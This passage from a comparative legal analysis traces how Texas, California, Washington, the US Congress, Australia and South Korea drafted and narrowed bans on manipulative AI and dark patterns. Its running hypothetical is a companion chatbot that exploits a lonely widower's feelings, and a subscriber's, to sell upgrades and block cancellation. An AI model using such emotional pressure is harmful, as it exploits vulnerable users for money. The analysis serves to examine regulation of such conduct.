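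Chapter 17 contains the main Texas consumer protection law, which already applied to companies that deceive customers through software. The new clause therefore made little additional conduct illegal, and it added a requirement of intent. Oddly, it applied that requirement to the AI system, so a court would have had to decide whether software can intend anything or whether the legislature meant the company behind it.

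The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency removed the second clause, a ban on deceptive trade practices, on 2 April. According to its minutes (2025), the committee adopted a complete substitute for the bill that day without objection and approved it by 13 votes to none. The committee's *Bill Analysis* lists the ban among the provisions that the substitute omits, but gives no reason. The decision may have been made earlier, because a health technology group had already mentioned a forthcoming substitute in its comments for the hearing on 26 March.

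The House passed the bill by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April, according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) shows that a Senate committee did not change the remaining manipulation clause. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill into law on 22 June.

Section 552.052 of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) forbids anyone to build or use AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to hurt or kill themselves, to hurt somebody else or to commit crimes.

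| | House Bill 1709, December 2024 | House Bill 149 as filed, March 2025 | Law as signed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Incitement to self-harm, harm or crime; deceptive trade practices | Incitement to self-harm, harm or crime |
| Intent | Aim or effect | Required | Required |
| Effect on the decision | Impairs informed choice and changes the decision | No condition | No condition |
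| Harm | Significant, actual or likely | No separate condition | No separate condition |
| Who is bound | Businesses other than small ones | Small businesses too | Small businesses too |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |

The final clause is wider than the first in some respects. It applies to small companies, and the state need not show that anyone's judgement was impaired or that anyone was harmed. But it is no longer a ban on manipulation in the usual sense. Subject to the law's protection for free speech, it appears to cover a company that builds a chatbot to persuade people to block a road illegally, even if the chatbot uses only accurate facts and sound arguments, while leaving out nearly every form of commercial manipulation.

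### A lonely customer under three texts

Suppose a companion app learns from its sales data that people buy more upgrades when they are lonely. A 70-year-old widower in Houston tells the chatbot that his house is too quiet. It replies that it hates to leave him alone tonight, and that it could talk to him by voice for another $40 a month. The offer is genuine, and he accepts. Over the next year he spends $480 he would otherwise have kept.

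Under House Bill 1709, the state would have had a plausible case. The chatbot exploited the user's loneliness, and it would not matter that he noticed the appeal to his feelings, because only subliminal techniques had to be beyond a person's consciousness. The state would not have needed to prove that a manager ordered this, since the effect on his behaviour could be enough. The company could still argue that software that merely followed sales data was not "purposefully" manipulative. To show that he would otherwise have refused the upgrade, the attorney general might compare upgrade sales on lonely evenings with sales on ordinary ones.

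The harm requirement would have been the main obstacle, because $480 may not count as significant. The attorney general could have pointed out that the text also covered harm to a "group of persons" and added up the losses of all the app's customers. The companion ban would have been easier to use if the software had chosen its message based on his age or widowhood, because that ban required only some harm. Even then, the company could have avoided a penalty by fixing the problem within 30 days.

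House Bill 149 as filed would probably not have helped him. Buying a voice plan isn't self-harm or a crime, and the chatbot told him nothing false. If the chatbot had falsely said the offer expired at midnight, the clause on deceptive trade practices might have applied, provided the state could prove intent.

The enacted law does not cover the sale, with or without the false deadline. The buyer could still use Chapter 17 against the false deadline. He might also argue that the sale was unconscionable, which under that chapter means taking grossly unfair advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity. It is doubtful that loneliness counts as a lack of capacity.

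The intent requirement matters even more for the harms the law names. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself has most likely picked up a tendency to agree with him, and a company would be unlikely to want that outcome. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, conclude that the intent requirements protect companies from liability for inadvertently engaging in prohibited conduct. They expect the law to lead to many investigations and few punishments, since the attorney general can demand documents after a single consumer complaint. Companies also have several defences, including that they discovered the violation through their own testing.

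### Did anyone object to the definition?

In *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), the law firm Fulton Jeang PLLC calls "subliminal techniques" an "opaque" concept and the old clause "swampy", and welcomes the new clause as more precise. The firm had first criticised the term in January, two months before the rewrite, so the drafters could have seen the objection.

The objection was reasonable, since the EU had also left the term undefined, but it explains only part of what happened. Capriglione could have deleted the two words and kept the ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques. Both of his bills also required certain notices about AI to avoid any "dark pattern", as Texas privacy law defines it, and he could have based the manipulation ban on that definition.

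Other critics hardly mentioned manipulation. Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead*, a long attack on House Bill 1709, mentions subliminal manipulation once, in a list of banned uses, and is mostly about discrimination liability, paperwork and the powers of a proposed AI council. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* reproduces a letter objecting to the earlier draft's compliance costs and to rules modelled on those of California and Colorado. More than 20 organisations signed the letter, according to Americans for Tax Reform.

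Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* called the list of prohibited uses "vague and overbroad", but its examples were biometric data, sensitive attributes and emotion recognition. Some of its criticism also applied to an earlier draft, since Capriglione had removed the ban on emotion recognition and the consumers' right to sue before he filed the bill.

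### Politics, overlap and free speech

A political explanation fits the March rewrite much better. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reported that free-market and libertarian groups had harshly criticized the first bill as a "blue-state model", and that their criticism carried more weight because of the Trump administration's relatively hands-off approach to AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had opposed the first bill, praised the second for steering Texas away from "a European-style regulatory approach".

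*The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, from the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), gives much the same account from the side that supported regulation. It blames the technology lobby and a change of mood among Republicans after Trump took office in January 2025. Each side had an interest in exaggerating how much politics mattered, one to claim a victory and the other to excuse a defeat. But their accounts agree on the timing, and the rewrite cut far more than the manipulation clause. It removed the duties on high-risk systems and limited the ban on social scoring to government. The manipulation clause was probably cut because of a dispute about other things, and its European wording is unlikely to have helped.

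Capriglione explained the changes only in general terms. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues "didn't want to be overburdensome", wanted to protect people from "some of the biggest harms" and were "listening to industry". The director of the legislature's technology caucus told Pluribus News that the new bill better reflected "stakeholder input". These remarks support the view that industry pressure narrowed the bill, and they explain why the remaining clause names only grave harms, but they do not show that any company asked for the manipulation ban to be removed.

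Robert Brown, a lawyer quoted by the IAPP, suggested that legislators might have scaled back the law to placate members of Congress who wanted a ten-year halt to state AI regulation. Capriglione said that most of the work came before Congress raised the idea. The manipulation clause had reached its final scope by 2 April, so it is unlikely that the federal proposal caused legislators to narrow it.

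The deceptive trade practices clause was most likely omitted because it overlapped with existing law. It only repeated Chapter 17 with an extra condition, so it was easy to give up. Industry pressure is another possible reason. In the Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025), the Business Software Alliance asked the committee to consider how the section on prohibited uses would affect its members. But the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, supported the bill and described it as a ban on "intentional deception or manipulation". Its support suggests that an industry that studies consumers in order to influence them could accept a ban that required intent.

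Free speech does not explain either change. Every version from the first draft on included a provision against reading the law as a restriction on free speech. The constitutional objections concerned a different clause, which House Bill 149 added to stop AI systems and online services from discriminating against political views. Czerniawski (2025), of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, told the committee that this clause would conflict with a Supreme Court decision on the editorial discretion of social media platforms. He also thanked Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" from the earlier bill, but did not mention manipulation. The Senate later replaced the political clause with a narrower ban on AI built solely to infringe constitutional rights.

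The trade group NetChoice made the same constitutional complaint. It also argued, more directly on manipulation, that the bill's unclear definition of "intent" would make companies liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. The April substitute largely meets that objection by protecting a company from liability if somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way. But if a chatbot encourages self-harm, the company might now argue that the user steered the conversation there.

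The Senate also made one addition to the bill, a ban on chatbots that imitate a child in sexual conversations. Like the EU's ban on undressing software, it describes an output that an inspector can recognise, although the Texas ban applies only if the company acted intentionally. Legislators had just cut the bill to a fraction of its original size, but they were evidently still willing to add to it when the conduct was specific and nobody wanted to defend it.

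### California's unpredictable rewards

California's legislators began with a narrower problem, chatbots that keep people talking. Senate Bill 243, which Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025, originally required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. Slot machines work the same way, and players keep pulling because any pull might pay. The provision also covered encouraging people to use the chatbot more or respond more often.

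The part about rewards is fairly precise if an app hands out badges or unlocks special messages, since an inspector can look up the reward schedule. It is harder to apply to conversation, because a language model's replies vary and a lonely user may get an unusually tender message at unpredictable moments even if nobody planned it. The part about encouraging use is too broad, because it also covers a chatbot that helps users practise Spanish every day.

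Amendments removed the whole rewards provision before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. The final law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine where a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. None of these duties requires anyone to decide what manipulation is. Senator Josh Becker, a co-author, told TechCrunch that the amended bill avoided demands that were technically infeasible or only created paperwork. He was speaking of the whole bill, but his remark fits the rewards provision. It is closer to an admission of a drafting problem than anything on record in Texas.

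Assembly Bill 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went further. Its final text barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety, or pursuing engagement at the expense of the other safeguards. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed Senate Bill 243, saying that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

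He objected to the standard, not the list. Almost any chatbot is capable of flattering a child, so a company could comply only by keeping children off it. A duty to take reasonable measures against the same conduct would have been much easier to meet.

### Washington names the techniques

Washington State took that approach in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" in companion chatbots used by minors. The law describes these as techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Its examples include excessive praise meant to create attachment, prompting a child to come back for emotional support, pretending to be lonely or hurt when a child wants to end a conversation or delete an account, and asking for purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

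These examples cover both of the cases that gave other drafters trouble. A chatbot's plea about lonely evenings, sent to a 15-year-old who is trying to leave, counts as simulated distress at a goodbye. A voice plan offered as the only way to stay close counts as a purchase tied to the relationship. The state need not prove that the child was unaware of the influence, suffered significant harm or would otherwise have decided differently. Some examples still depend on what an output is designed to do, but an investigator can begin by reading the chat logs.

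The word "manipulative" survived in Washington because examples clarify it and because companies only have to take reasonable measures, rather than guarantee compliance. Limiting the ban to minors probably helped too, since few legislators will defend letting companies make children feel guilty for logging off. But that limit leaves adults unprotected, so the 70-year-old widower in Houston would get no help from this ban if he moved to Seattle.

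## Why did dark-pattern definitions last in US privacy law?

Two years before Texas gave up its ban on manipulative AI, it passed a privacy law that defines dark patterns. Giovanni Capriglione sponsored that law too. Its definition, which is still in force, covers interfaces that substantially subvert or impair "user autonomy, decision-making, or choice", wording hardly more precise than that of his first AI bill. The phrase seems to have come from a federal bill that Congress never passed, and California adopted it before Texas did. It has lasted partly because privacy law mostly uses it to decide whether a click counts as consent, which a regulator can do without working out what harm the click did.

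### The federal bill

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019), or DETOUR Act. It would have barred online services with more than 100 million users from building an interface to get people's consent or data if its aim, or a substantial effect, was "obscuring, subverting, or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". A company could have violated the ban without intending to and without causing harm. But the ban would not have covered a fake countdown timer used only to sell headphones, because the timer would have collected neither consent nor data.

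The senators tried again with the U.S. Senate's 2021 version and the U.S. Senate's 2023 version.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface ban | Purpose or substantial effect of impairing autonomy, decision-making or choice, to get consent or data | Same | Same |
| "User autonomy" | Undefined | Undefined | "Technical ability" to use an interface as one intends |
| Experiments that need each user's consent | All behavioural or psychological experiments | Same | Only those designed to alter users' emotions |
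| Ban on encouraging compulsive use | Services for under-13s | Same | Services for under-17s |
| Who says which designs are safe | An industry body and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Same | The FTC, using research by a federal standards institute |

The 2023 definition of autonomy is unusual because it is measurable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to develop usability tests of whether people can reach their goals in an interface. A tester might ask 100 people to refuse tracking on a social network and count how many succeed. But the test works only if people know what they want from the start. If a companion chatbot's plea makes a subscriber stop wanting to cancel, she can still technically do so. The ban might still cover the plea, because the senators left "decision making" and "choice" undefined.

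The rule on experiments goes back to 2014, when Warner asked the FTC to investigate a Facebook study. According to Augusta Free Press' *Senators introduce bill to ban manipulative dark patterns*, the company had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study the effect on their emotions. The 2019 bill went much further. A platform that showed half its users a blue button and half a green one to see which got more clicks would arguably have needed informed consent from all of them, and a line in the terms of service would not have counted.

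The 2023 version required consent only for interventions designed to "alter or manipulate the emotions of users". This would have covered the Facebook study but not the coloured buttons. Unfortunately, it would also have left out a test of which consent screen gets the most people to hand over their contacts, which is how a company would find its most effective dark pattern. The interface ban would still have applied to the winning screen. The 2023 version also loosened a safe harbour for minor design changes, withholding it only from changes made "solely" to obtain consent or data. Earlier versions had withheld it from changes made with that purpose, even if they had others.

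The text does not explain why the sponsors narrowed it. A 2023 press release from Senator Warner's office described a ban on interfaces that "intentionally impair" choice, although the bill still covered unintended effects. Perhaps the sponsors found deliberate trickery easier to campaign against.

The bill died in committee in January 2025, according to BillTrack50. One critic, the think tank American Action Forum, objected that it "massively extends current FTC authority". That was a fair description, since violating the bill would have counted as breaking an FTC rule, for which the agency can seek fines. Most bills in Congress die in committee, so the failure is weak evidence of a flaw in the definition.

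### From a ballot measure to other states

In November 2020, California's voters approved amendments to the state's consumer privacy act. The amended act defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" autonomy, decision-making or choice, and leaves the details to regulation. The wording is too close to the DETOUR Act's to be a coincidence, but it doesn't mention purpose. California also uses the definition differently. The key rule, which the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, quotes in an enforcement advisory, is that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent".

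Voters had to accept or reject the whole text of California's 2020 ballot measure, so no committee could cut its definition of dark patterns. Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and other states then put nearly the same definition and the same rule on consent into their own privacy acts. The legislatures in those states could have removed the definition, but they kept it.

One explanation is that the definition survived because its legal consequences were minor. Under Capriglione's first AI bill, a company that manipulated someone faced a heavy fine. Under his privacy law, consent obtained through a dark pattern is invalid, and the company faces a penalty only if it goes on to use the data without valid consent. Capriglione kept the vague phrase where it invalidated consent but dropped vague words where they created an offence, which fits this explanation well.

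Two other bills don't fit this explanation well. The DETOUR Act was also limited to consent and data, but it failed. In 2022, California's legislature voted unanimously for an outright ban on certain dark patterns aimed at children, using the same definition. So legislators were willing to attach penalties to the phrase, at least when children were involved.

Few people fought the definition, probably because the stakes were low. That doesn't explain why regulators have been able to use it, which has more to do with what they must show. Invalid consent is a wrong in itself, so they don't need to show that it harmed the person in some other way. Privacy law is also based on an assumption about which choice protects people. When someone decides whether to let a company sell her data, refusing is the safe option. When she is talking to a companion chatbot, it is much less obvious whether staying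 or leaving is better for her.

### Counting clicks

California's regulators had to turn the definition into rules companies could follow. The state's attorney general began with rules against dark patterns in the process of opting out of data sales, as Rattigan describes in *Dark Patterns and the CCPA*. The privacy agency then wrote fuller rules that also covered consent, so that a consumer's choice would be "freely made and not manipulated, subverted, or impaired" (CPPA, 2022).

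The version in force since January, published by CPPA (2026), has five principles. A method of giving consent or making a privacy request must be easy to understand, symmetrical, free of confusing language, free of choice architecture that interferes with the choice, and easy to carry out. Most of the examples are things an inspector can check from a screenshot:

- Opting out of a data sale may not take more steps than opting in.
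- "Yes" and "Ask me later" is not a valid pair of options, because there is no way to refuse.
- A banner that offers "Accept All" must not make people go through "More Information" to decline.
- The "yes" button may not be larger or more eye-catching than the "no" button.
- A countdown clock next to a consent choice is misleading if the discount is not really limited.
- Closing a pop-up does not count as agreeing.

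"Symmetry" is a slightly misleading name, because companies can make the more private option easier to choose than the less private one, but not harder.

Suppose the companion app asks the subscriber whether it may sell her conversations to data brokers, with a large "Yes" and a small "Ask me later". The screen fails two checks, and the law treats the company as if it had never asked. The company redesigns the screen with equal buttons for "Yes" and "No", which pass, but now the character she talks to writes above them that sharing would mean so much to it. If the message also claimed falsely that the app would shut down without her data, the ban on misleading statements would apply. If the message only appeals to her feelings, the agency would have to rely on the general standard and show that the message substantially impaired her choice.

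The regulations sensibly treat intent as one factor among others. If a company learns that its interface impairs users' choices and doesn't fix it, the interface is still a dark pattern, even if the company didn't intend that effect. This rule would suit software that develops manipulative behavior in training, because the company would become responsible once it found out.

In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency fined Honda $632,500 for several violations. One was a cookie tool that took two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to allow them. The agency could show this violation by counting steps, without having to argue about users' autonomy.

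### When influence is speech

A US ban on manipulation must also be constitutional. Courts can block a law as too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if its wording encourages arbitrary enforcement. They apply this test more strictly when the law affects speech.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech raises a different problem. Under the test described in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, a court first decides whether the law regulates expression at all. If it does, and it singles out speech for what it communicates, the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test known as strict scrutiny. A content-neutral law faces a milder test.

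A rule that two buttons must be the same size has little to do with anyone's message, while a ban on telling a customer that the evenings will be lonely without her is plainly about the message. The court also notes that a law can trigger strict scrutiny by defining speech by its "function or purpose", as many definitions of manipulation do. Adding an intent requirement may make a ban clearer but also make it look more like a rule about speech. False claims are much safer to ban because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection.

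Courts have not settled whether personalised software is protected speech. In the summer of 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that bars social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Meta, Google and TikTok had brought the challenge, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge compared such a feed to a "mirror" of the user's own interests and held that it was not protected speech. This reasoning would be hard to extend to a chatbot, because a feed arranges other people's posts while a chatbot produces sentences, which users may have a right to read whether or not the software has any speech rights.

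### NetChoice against the Design Code

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which passed unanimously in 2022, covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. It forbids companies to use dark patterns to lead children to provide more personal information than the service needs, give up privacy protections, or take an action that the company knows or has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Fines run up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

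NetChoice, the trade association that later objected to the Texas AI bill, sued before the Code took effect. In 2023, District Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole law because it likely violated the First Amendment. While California was appealing, the Supreme Court ruled in another NetChoice case that anyone challenging a whole law on free-speech grounds must show the full range of what it regulates and weigh its unconstitutional uses against the rest. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit therefore lifted most of the block, but still barred California from making companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content.

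When the case went back to Judge Freeman, she blocked the entire Code again. But she reached a different conclusion on dark patterns, finding that NetChoice was unlikely to win its free-speech challenge to that clause but likely to win on vagueness.

On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed with her about vagueness. The judges objected to the words "materially detrimental", which could cover anything from financial exploitation to "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". The clause also referred to "the child" in the singular. If a video app with ten million young users plays the next episode automatically and one of those users is tired at school, the company cannot tell whether it has broken the law. California replied that a company is liable only if it had reason to know of the harm. The court answered that this requirement doesn't help when nobody can say what the company is supposed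 to know.

The state had pointed out that the Code defines "dark pattern", but the judges said the definition does not help a company tell one kind of harm from another. They did not say whether the definition itself was clear enough, so the case has not really tested it. Their objection seems to apply only to the third of the clause's three parts, but the injunction covers the whole clause. The injunction is also preliminary, based on which side is likely to win.

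Many of the Code's other provisions took effect on 3 April, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argued in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the legislature could remove the vague words, and that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina had already avoided them.

California did roughly that with Assembly Bill 2246, by Buffy Wicks, which repeals and replaces the Code and became law on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the bill as a copy of parts of the Code without the provisions that courts had found unconstitutional. An analysis for the California Assembly mentions the "vague language" in the dark-patterns ban. As the California Legislature summarised it before the final vote, the new clause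 forbids using dark patterns to get children to provide more personal information than is reasonably expected. The summary does not mention detrimental actions in that clause. The fines are twice as high. The bill was not an urgency measure, so it would normally take effect in January 2027. The court's order still blocks the old clause.

This is the best-documented case so far of drafters narrowing a manipulation rule because its wording was unclear. The court objected to the wording that described the harm, not to the definition of the technique. Removing the harm test left a rule about data, much closer to the consent clauses that had lasted elsewhere. The clause in Capriglione's first AI bill that left "significant harm" undefined might have met the same objection in court if he had not dropped it.

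### How the FTC manages without a definition

The FTC has never needed the DETOUR Act to pursue dark patterns. In court it relies on older law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It also published a report on dark patterns in 2022 (Gordon, Bastide and Prapaisilp, 2024, *California Privacy Protection Agency Warns Businesses Against "Dark Patterns"*).

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test mentions autonomy or how the influence works. A separate 2010 law on online subscriptions requires companies to disclose the terms, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

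In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over its Prime subscription, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC had accused Amazon of signing people up without their consent and deliberately making it hard to cancel. It called the designs dark patterns, but its legal claims were about unfair charges and breaches of the subscription law. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, though it had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

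The subscriber who lost $20 to her companion app would be better off under these rules than under the EU's AI Act, because the FTC treats a small loss to many people as a substantial injury. The false claim about her saved conversations is deceptive, and the small grey link might not meet the requirement for a simple way to cancel. The plea about lonely evenings is harder to challenge, because under the FTC's long-standing policy, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency could point to the money she kept paying, but the company would answer that she could have avoided the charge by clicking the link.

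## What did legislatures outside the EU and the US do?

In July 2026 Australia passed a ban on manipulating consumers that is broader than earlier versions and can apply even if the company was honest and the customer lost only time. South Korea narrowed its approach, replacing a proposed ban on interfering with consumers' decisions with a list of six designs. India kept a broad ban and lengthened the list attached to it. Brazil and China have also written rules in this area, but there is much less evidence on how their wording changed.

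### The two words Australia dropped

Australian law already forbade misleading conduct and "unconscionable" conduct, but a company could pressure customers without doing either. Courts set a high standard for unconscionability, and one judge said that acting unfairly is generally not enough. The Australian Treasury's consultation paper *Unfair trading practices* (2024) proposed a general ban to close this gap. It cited a Consumer Policy Research Centre survey in which 32% of Australians with subscriptions said they had felt pressured into keeping one they wanted to cancel.

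The proposed ban had two conditions. The company's conduct had to "unreasonably" distort or manipulate a consumer's economic decision-making or behaviour, and it had to cause "material detriment", financial or otherwise. A likely effect was enough to meet each condition.

Treasury said the qualifier "unreasonably" would protect commonplace and legitimate marketing. It took "material" to mean relevant and not insignificant, and said this second qualifier would limit the ban to sufficiently serious conduct and give businesses more certainty. Treasury also considered the EU's requirement that a trader fall short of professional diligence, but saw no need for it because the ban already covered only unreasonable conduct.

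In February 2026, the government published an exposure draft, a bill released for comment before it goes to parliament. The Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) dropped "material" and required only "detriment". When the government introduced the bill on 1 April, it had also removed "unreasonably" from the wording on manipulation.

| | Consultation paper, November 2024 | Exposure draft, February 2026 | Act, July 2026 |
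|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Unreasonably manipulates economic decision-making or behaviour | Unreasonably manipulates the consumer | Manipulates the consumer |
| Distortion | Unreasonably distorts economic decision-making or behaviour | Unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer decides | As exposure draft |
| Harm | Material detriment, financial or otherwise | Detriment, financial or otherwise | As exposure draft |
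| Example closest to dark patterns | Online design that unduly pressures, obstructs or undermines a consumer | An environment that unreasonably pressures or obstructs a consumer | As exposure draft, but naming "design elements in digital interfaces" |

The examples in the last row come from what Treasury calls a grey list. A practice on a grey list is unlawful only in some circumstances, unlike a blacklisted one.

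Judging from the wording, the government probably dropped "material" to match a law that businesses already knew. Australia's rules on unfair contract terms refer to terms that would cause detriment, "whether financial or otherwise", and the new ban uses the same phrase.

The reason for dropping "unreasonably" is harder to find. *Australia cracks down on unfair trading practices* (2026), from the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), from the Australian Parliamentary Library, both note the change, but neither reports an explanation from the government.

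The explanatory memorandum, the government's official commentary on the bill, describes manipulation as "wrongful interference with a consumer" that changes what she does, against her interests. Manipulation may exploit common biases and need not be dishonest, but it does not include "legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted marketing or sales practices". If manipulation is wrongful by definition, the word "unreasonably" in "unreasonably manipulate" is redundant and suggests that some manipulation is reasonable. The government may therefore have thought that deleting "unreasonably" would not change the meaning. But the limit on what counts as manipulation now appears only in the memorandum, which can help a court interpret the Act but is not part of it.

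### Would an adverb have made the ban clearer?

Business lawyers objected to the deletion. In its submission to a Senate inquiry, *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), a committee of the Law Council of Australia, the country's main lawyers' body, said the government had removed one threshold without replacing it. The committee wanted the ban to include a word such as "significantly", "materially" or "substantially", and warned that it could otherwise catch common and benign conduct. It also complained that the government had not explained "wrongful interference" or "generally accepted".

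The second complaint is stronger than the first. California's ban on designs that are "materially detrimental" to children contained the kind of word the lawyers wanted, and the Ninth Circuit still found it too vague. "Materially" raises the threshold without defining it. Adding the word would have spared companies some trivial cases, but explaining which sales practices count as accepted would have helped them more.

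Other business groups wanted a narrower definition of harm. According to the Parliamentary Library, the government's commentary says that detriment may include wasted time, frustration or diminished choice. The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, asked the government to limit it to material financial detriment. The finance industry's association wanted to count only harm that was foreseeable, economically meaningful and more than a trivial inconvenience. The government accepted neither limit, and parliament passed the bill without amendment on 2 July, as the law firm Mallesons reported in *New ACL obligations* (2026).

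The other main objection was overlap with existing law. The Law Council's committee doubted that there was a gap in the law, and banks and insurers warned of duplication. The government disagreed. It had chosen a general ban combined with specific rules on subscriptions and hidden fees, even though it expected the package to cost businesses an average of A$123.2 million a year, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices (DRIS)* (2025).

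For now, Australia's ban does not cover financial services or customers who buy in the course of business. The government was consulting on both limits when the bill passed. In *Unfair trading practices protections for small businesses* (2026), the Australian Treasury asked whether a version for small businesses should cover only financial detriment, or exempt conduct that a supplier reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests. Business groups had sought much the same limits on the consumer ban, without success. The government appears more willing to consider a narrow ban for small businesses than for consumers.

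Free speech seems to have played little part. The constitutional discussion in the Parliamentary Library's digest is about which federal powers support the law. A drafter in the United States would also have to ask whether a ban on manipulating customers restricts speech, and might well keep the adverb for that reason.

### The subscriber in Australia

If the companion app sells its $20 plan in Australia after 1 July 2027, when the law takes effect, the small grey cancellation link will be the easiest part of the case. The new subscription rules require every way of cancelling to be easy to find and straightforward, with only reasonably necessary steps. The consumer regulator can check this without deciding whether the link is manipulative. The false claim about saved conversations was already illegal as misleading conduct.

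The regulator would need to use the general ban against the plea about lonely evenings. It could argue that the message exploited her attachment to the character and led her to act against her interests, since she had already decided to leave. The charges that followed are a detriment, even if they were small.

The company's best defense might be that its industry accepts the practice, since most of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested used emotional farewells. A court would have to decide whose acceptance counts. If it is the industry's, the ban would protect people less as a manipulative tactic became more common, which can't be what the government wanted. The better reading is that a practice must also be acceptable to the people subjected to it, but the government's commentary leaves this open.

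Proving the effect on a customer may take expert evidence. In *Dark patterns, online traps and "confirm shaming"* (2026), the law firm Clayton Utz suggested that companies might have to hire cognitive psychologists to show that their designs do not unreasonably manipulate anyone. The firm was writing about the exposure draft. The word "unreasonably" has since been removed, but evidence is still needed.

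### South Korea's six designs

South Korea started with something close to a general clause. In 2022 Lee Yong-woo, of the opposition Democratic Party, proposed amending the e-commerce law to prohibit online businesses from deceiving consumers and interfering with their decision-making, according to Koo in *Yongwoo Lee Proposes 'Dark Pattern Prevention Act' Against Consumer Deceptive Marketing*.

The competition and consumer regulator, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, then divided the problem into types. In April 2023 it identified 13 high-risk categories of dark pattern, as described in Shin & Kim's *Stricter regulation of online dark patterns*. The government and the ruling party agreed that a new law should deal with six of them. Asia Economy's *Yeo* gives the reason: existing law could not penalise those six. In slightly plainer terms than the official translation, they are:

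- renewing a subscription without making the renewal clear
- obstructing cancellation or withdrawal
- revealing the full price only in stages
- making one option look more important than another
- selecting options in advance
- interrupting people with the same request again and again

Asia Economy reported that a parliamentary committee merged five bills into one text covering these six types, drawing mainly on a proposal by another member, Song Seok-jun. The amendments passed in early 2024 and took effect on 14 February 2025. According to the law firm Yoon & Yang, the regulator allowed a grace period, then promised to investigate on its own initiative and to issue corrective orders and fines for clear violations.

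Korean drafters cut their list from 13 types of design to six because existing law already covered the rest, and officials, unusually, gave this reason while the law was still being drafted. The drafters banned only the designs that the old law missed, so a Korean company can check its website against the six types. The EU gave the same reason for exempting so much from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the result was much worse. Its negotiators exempted whatever other laws covered and left courts and platforms to work out what was still banned.

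However, overlap doesn't explain why the committee didn't adopt Lee's broader wording. The committee could have banned the six designs and added a general clause for new ones. Drafters may have found "interfering with decision-making" too vague, or businesses may have preferred a list they could comply with, but there is no direct evidence for either.

The grey link probably counts as obstructing cancellation, and its contrast with the large pause button probably counts as making one option look more important. The plea fits none of the six categories unless the chatbot keeps repeating it. Under Lee's wording, a regulator could at least have argued that the plea interfered with the subscriber's decision.

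### India's longer list

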